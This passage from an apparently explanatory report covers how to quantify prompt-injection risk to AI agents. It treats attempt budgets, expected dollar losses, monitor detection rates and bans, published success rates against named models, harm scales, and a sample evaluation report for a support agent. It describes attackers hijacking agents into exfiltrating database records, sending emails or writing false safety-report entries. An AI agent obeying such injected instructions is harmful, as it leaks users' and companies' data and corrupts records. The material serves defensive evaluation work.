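The emails account for more than half of the compromises but less than 3% of the expected loss when the database is safe. The expected loss depends most on p in the database scenarios, which barely affected the average risk. Raising that p from zero to its upper bound moved the average risk from 12% to 13%, but it raises the expected loss per attacker from about $260 to $12,000. For 20 attackers, that is an increase from about $5,000 to $240,000 a year.

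The 34,000 attempts that seemed excessive could therefore be worth their cost. If they all failed, the upper figure would fall to about $1,300 per attacker. Limiting the agent to reading one record at a time would probably be cheaper, and the company wouldn't have to infer from failed attempts that a bulk theft was unlikely.

Attackers presumably prefer databases to harmless emails. If all of them targeted the database, the upper estimate of expected loss would rise from $12,000 to about $19,500 per attacker, even though the chance of a compromise would drop from 12% to at most 2%.

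Published results show similar differences between goals. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues separated attacks that only changed the agent's answer from attacks that changed something in an application. Within 64 attempts, answer-changing attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 40.6% of scenarios, and application-changing attacks succeeded in 7.9%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. Across all goals, attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Claude Sonnet 5, but application-changing attacks succeeded 3.6 times as often. A deployer whose agent only answers questions should therefore use a different column from one whose agent makes bookings.

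Aljumaily and colleagues rate harm from 0 to 10 according to the tool the attacker gets to use, with 3 for writing a file and 10 for sending out confidential data. They simulated a model that always obeys the attacker, so only outside checks could stop an attack. With a simple list of permitted tools, attacks succeeded in 92% of cases and caused severe harm, rated 8 or more, in 62%. Careful checks on what the agent passed to each tool cut the success rate by a third, to 62%, and the rate of severe harm by seven eighths, to 8%. The scale ignores what the agent writes, so a false entry in a safety report would score only 3. Any such scale involves judgment, which is a reason to publish the success rate for each goal next to the weighted total.

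### What to report

Official guidance covers only parts of this calculation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the EU, explicitly excludes adversarial testing and agent evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft standard for benchmarks, and NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses may depend on unstated assumptions or estimate uncertainty incorrectly. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* includes a template, but it is for safeguards against users who misuse a model.

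*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), comes closest to addressing retries. It distinguishes a test of a single trial from one in which users ask for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. It calls for confidence intervals, an account of how people checked automatic graders, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. It also advises evaluators to share attack methods only with developers and other trusted parties, not in public reports.

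Researchers have begun to report the attempt budget. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an adaptive attack program, gives success rates as a function of that budget. Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios that resist k adaptive attempts, which is 1 − ASR@k, and say which defences were off. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend that testers keep every prompt and response in order, including failed calls, and run the ordinary request as many times as the attack.

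Here is a short example report on the support agent, assuming that the transcript check found no false successes and the monitor flagged 247 failures.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | One ticket processed by a freshly reset agent; success means the email or data reached the attacker | Definition |
| Attack | Fixed texts, no learning between attempts | Test design |
| Safeguards | No cap or ban; monitor applied to the transcripts afterwards | Test design |
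| Attempts per scenario (n) | 50 | Test design |
| Counts | Listed for each scenario; totals of 50/500, 15/1,500 and 0/3,000 | Measured |
| Grader error | All 65 successes confirmed by hand; missed successes not checked | Measured in part |
| Risk at k = 1, 10 and 50 | 1.3%, 9.4% and 22% | Measured |
| Detection probability (d) | 5.0% of failures in the test | Measured for these attacks, assumed for others |
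| Attempt budget | 100 attempts on one account | Assumed |
| Risk at k = 100, no defence | 29%; 14% to 53% if p may vary in any way | Forecast |
| Risk at k = 100, ban on first flag | 12%; 13% if p is 0.1% in the database scenarios | Forecast |
| Yearly compromises | 2.4, if 20 attackers try | Forecast from an assumed number |

The measured entries apply to one configuration. Singh and Singh point out that changing the prompt, the resource limits or the grader changes the p that a test measures. If the company gives the agent a new tool or moves it to another model, the company has to repeat the test before reusing the forecasts.
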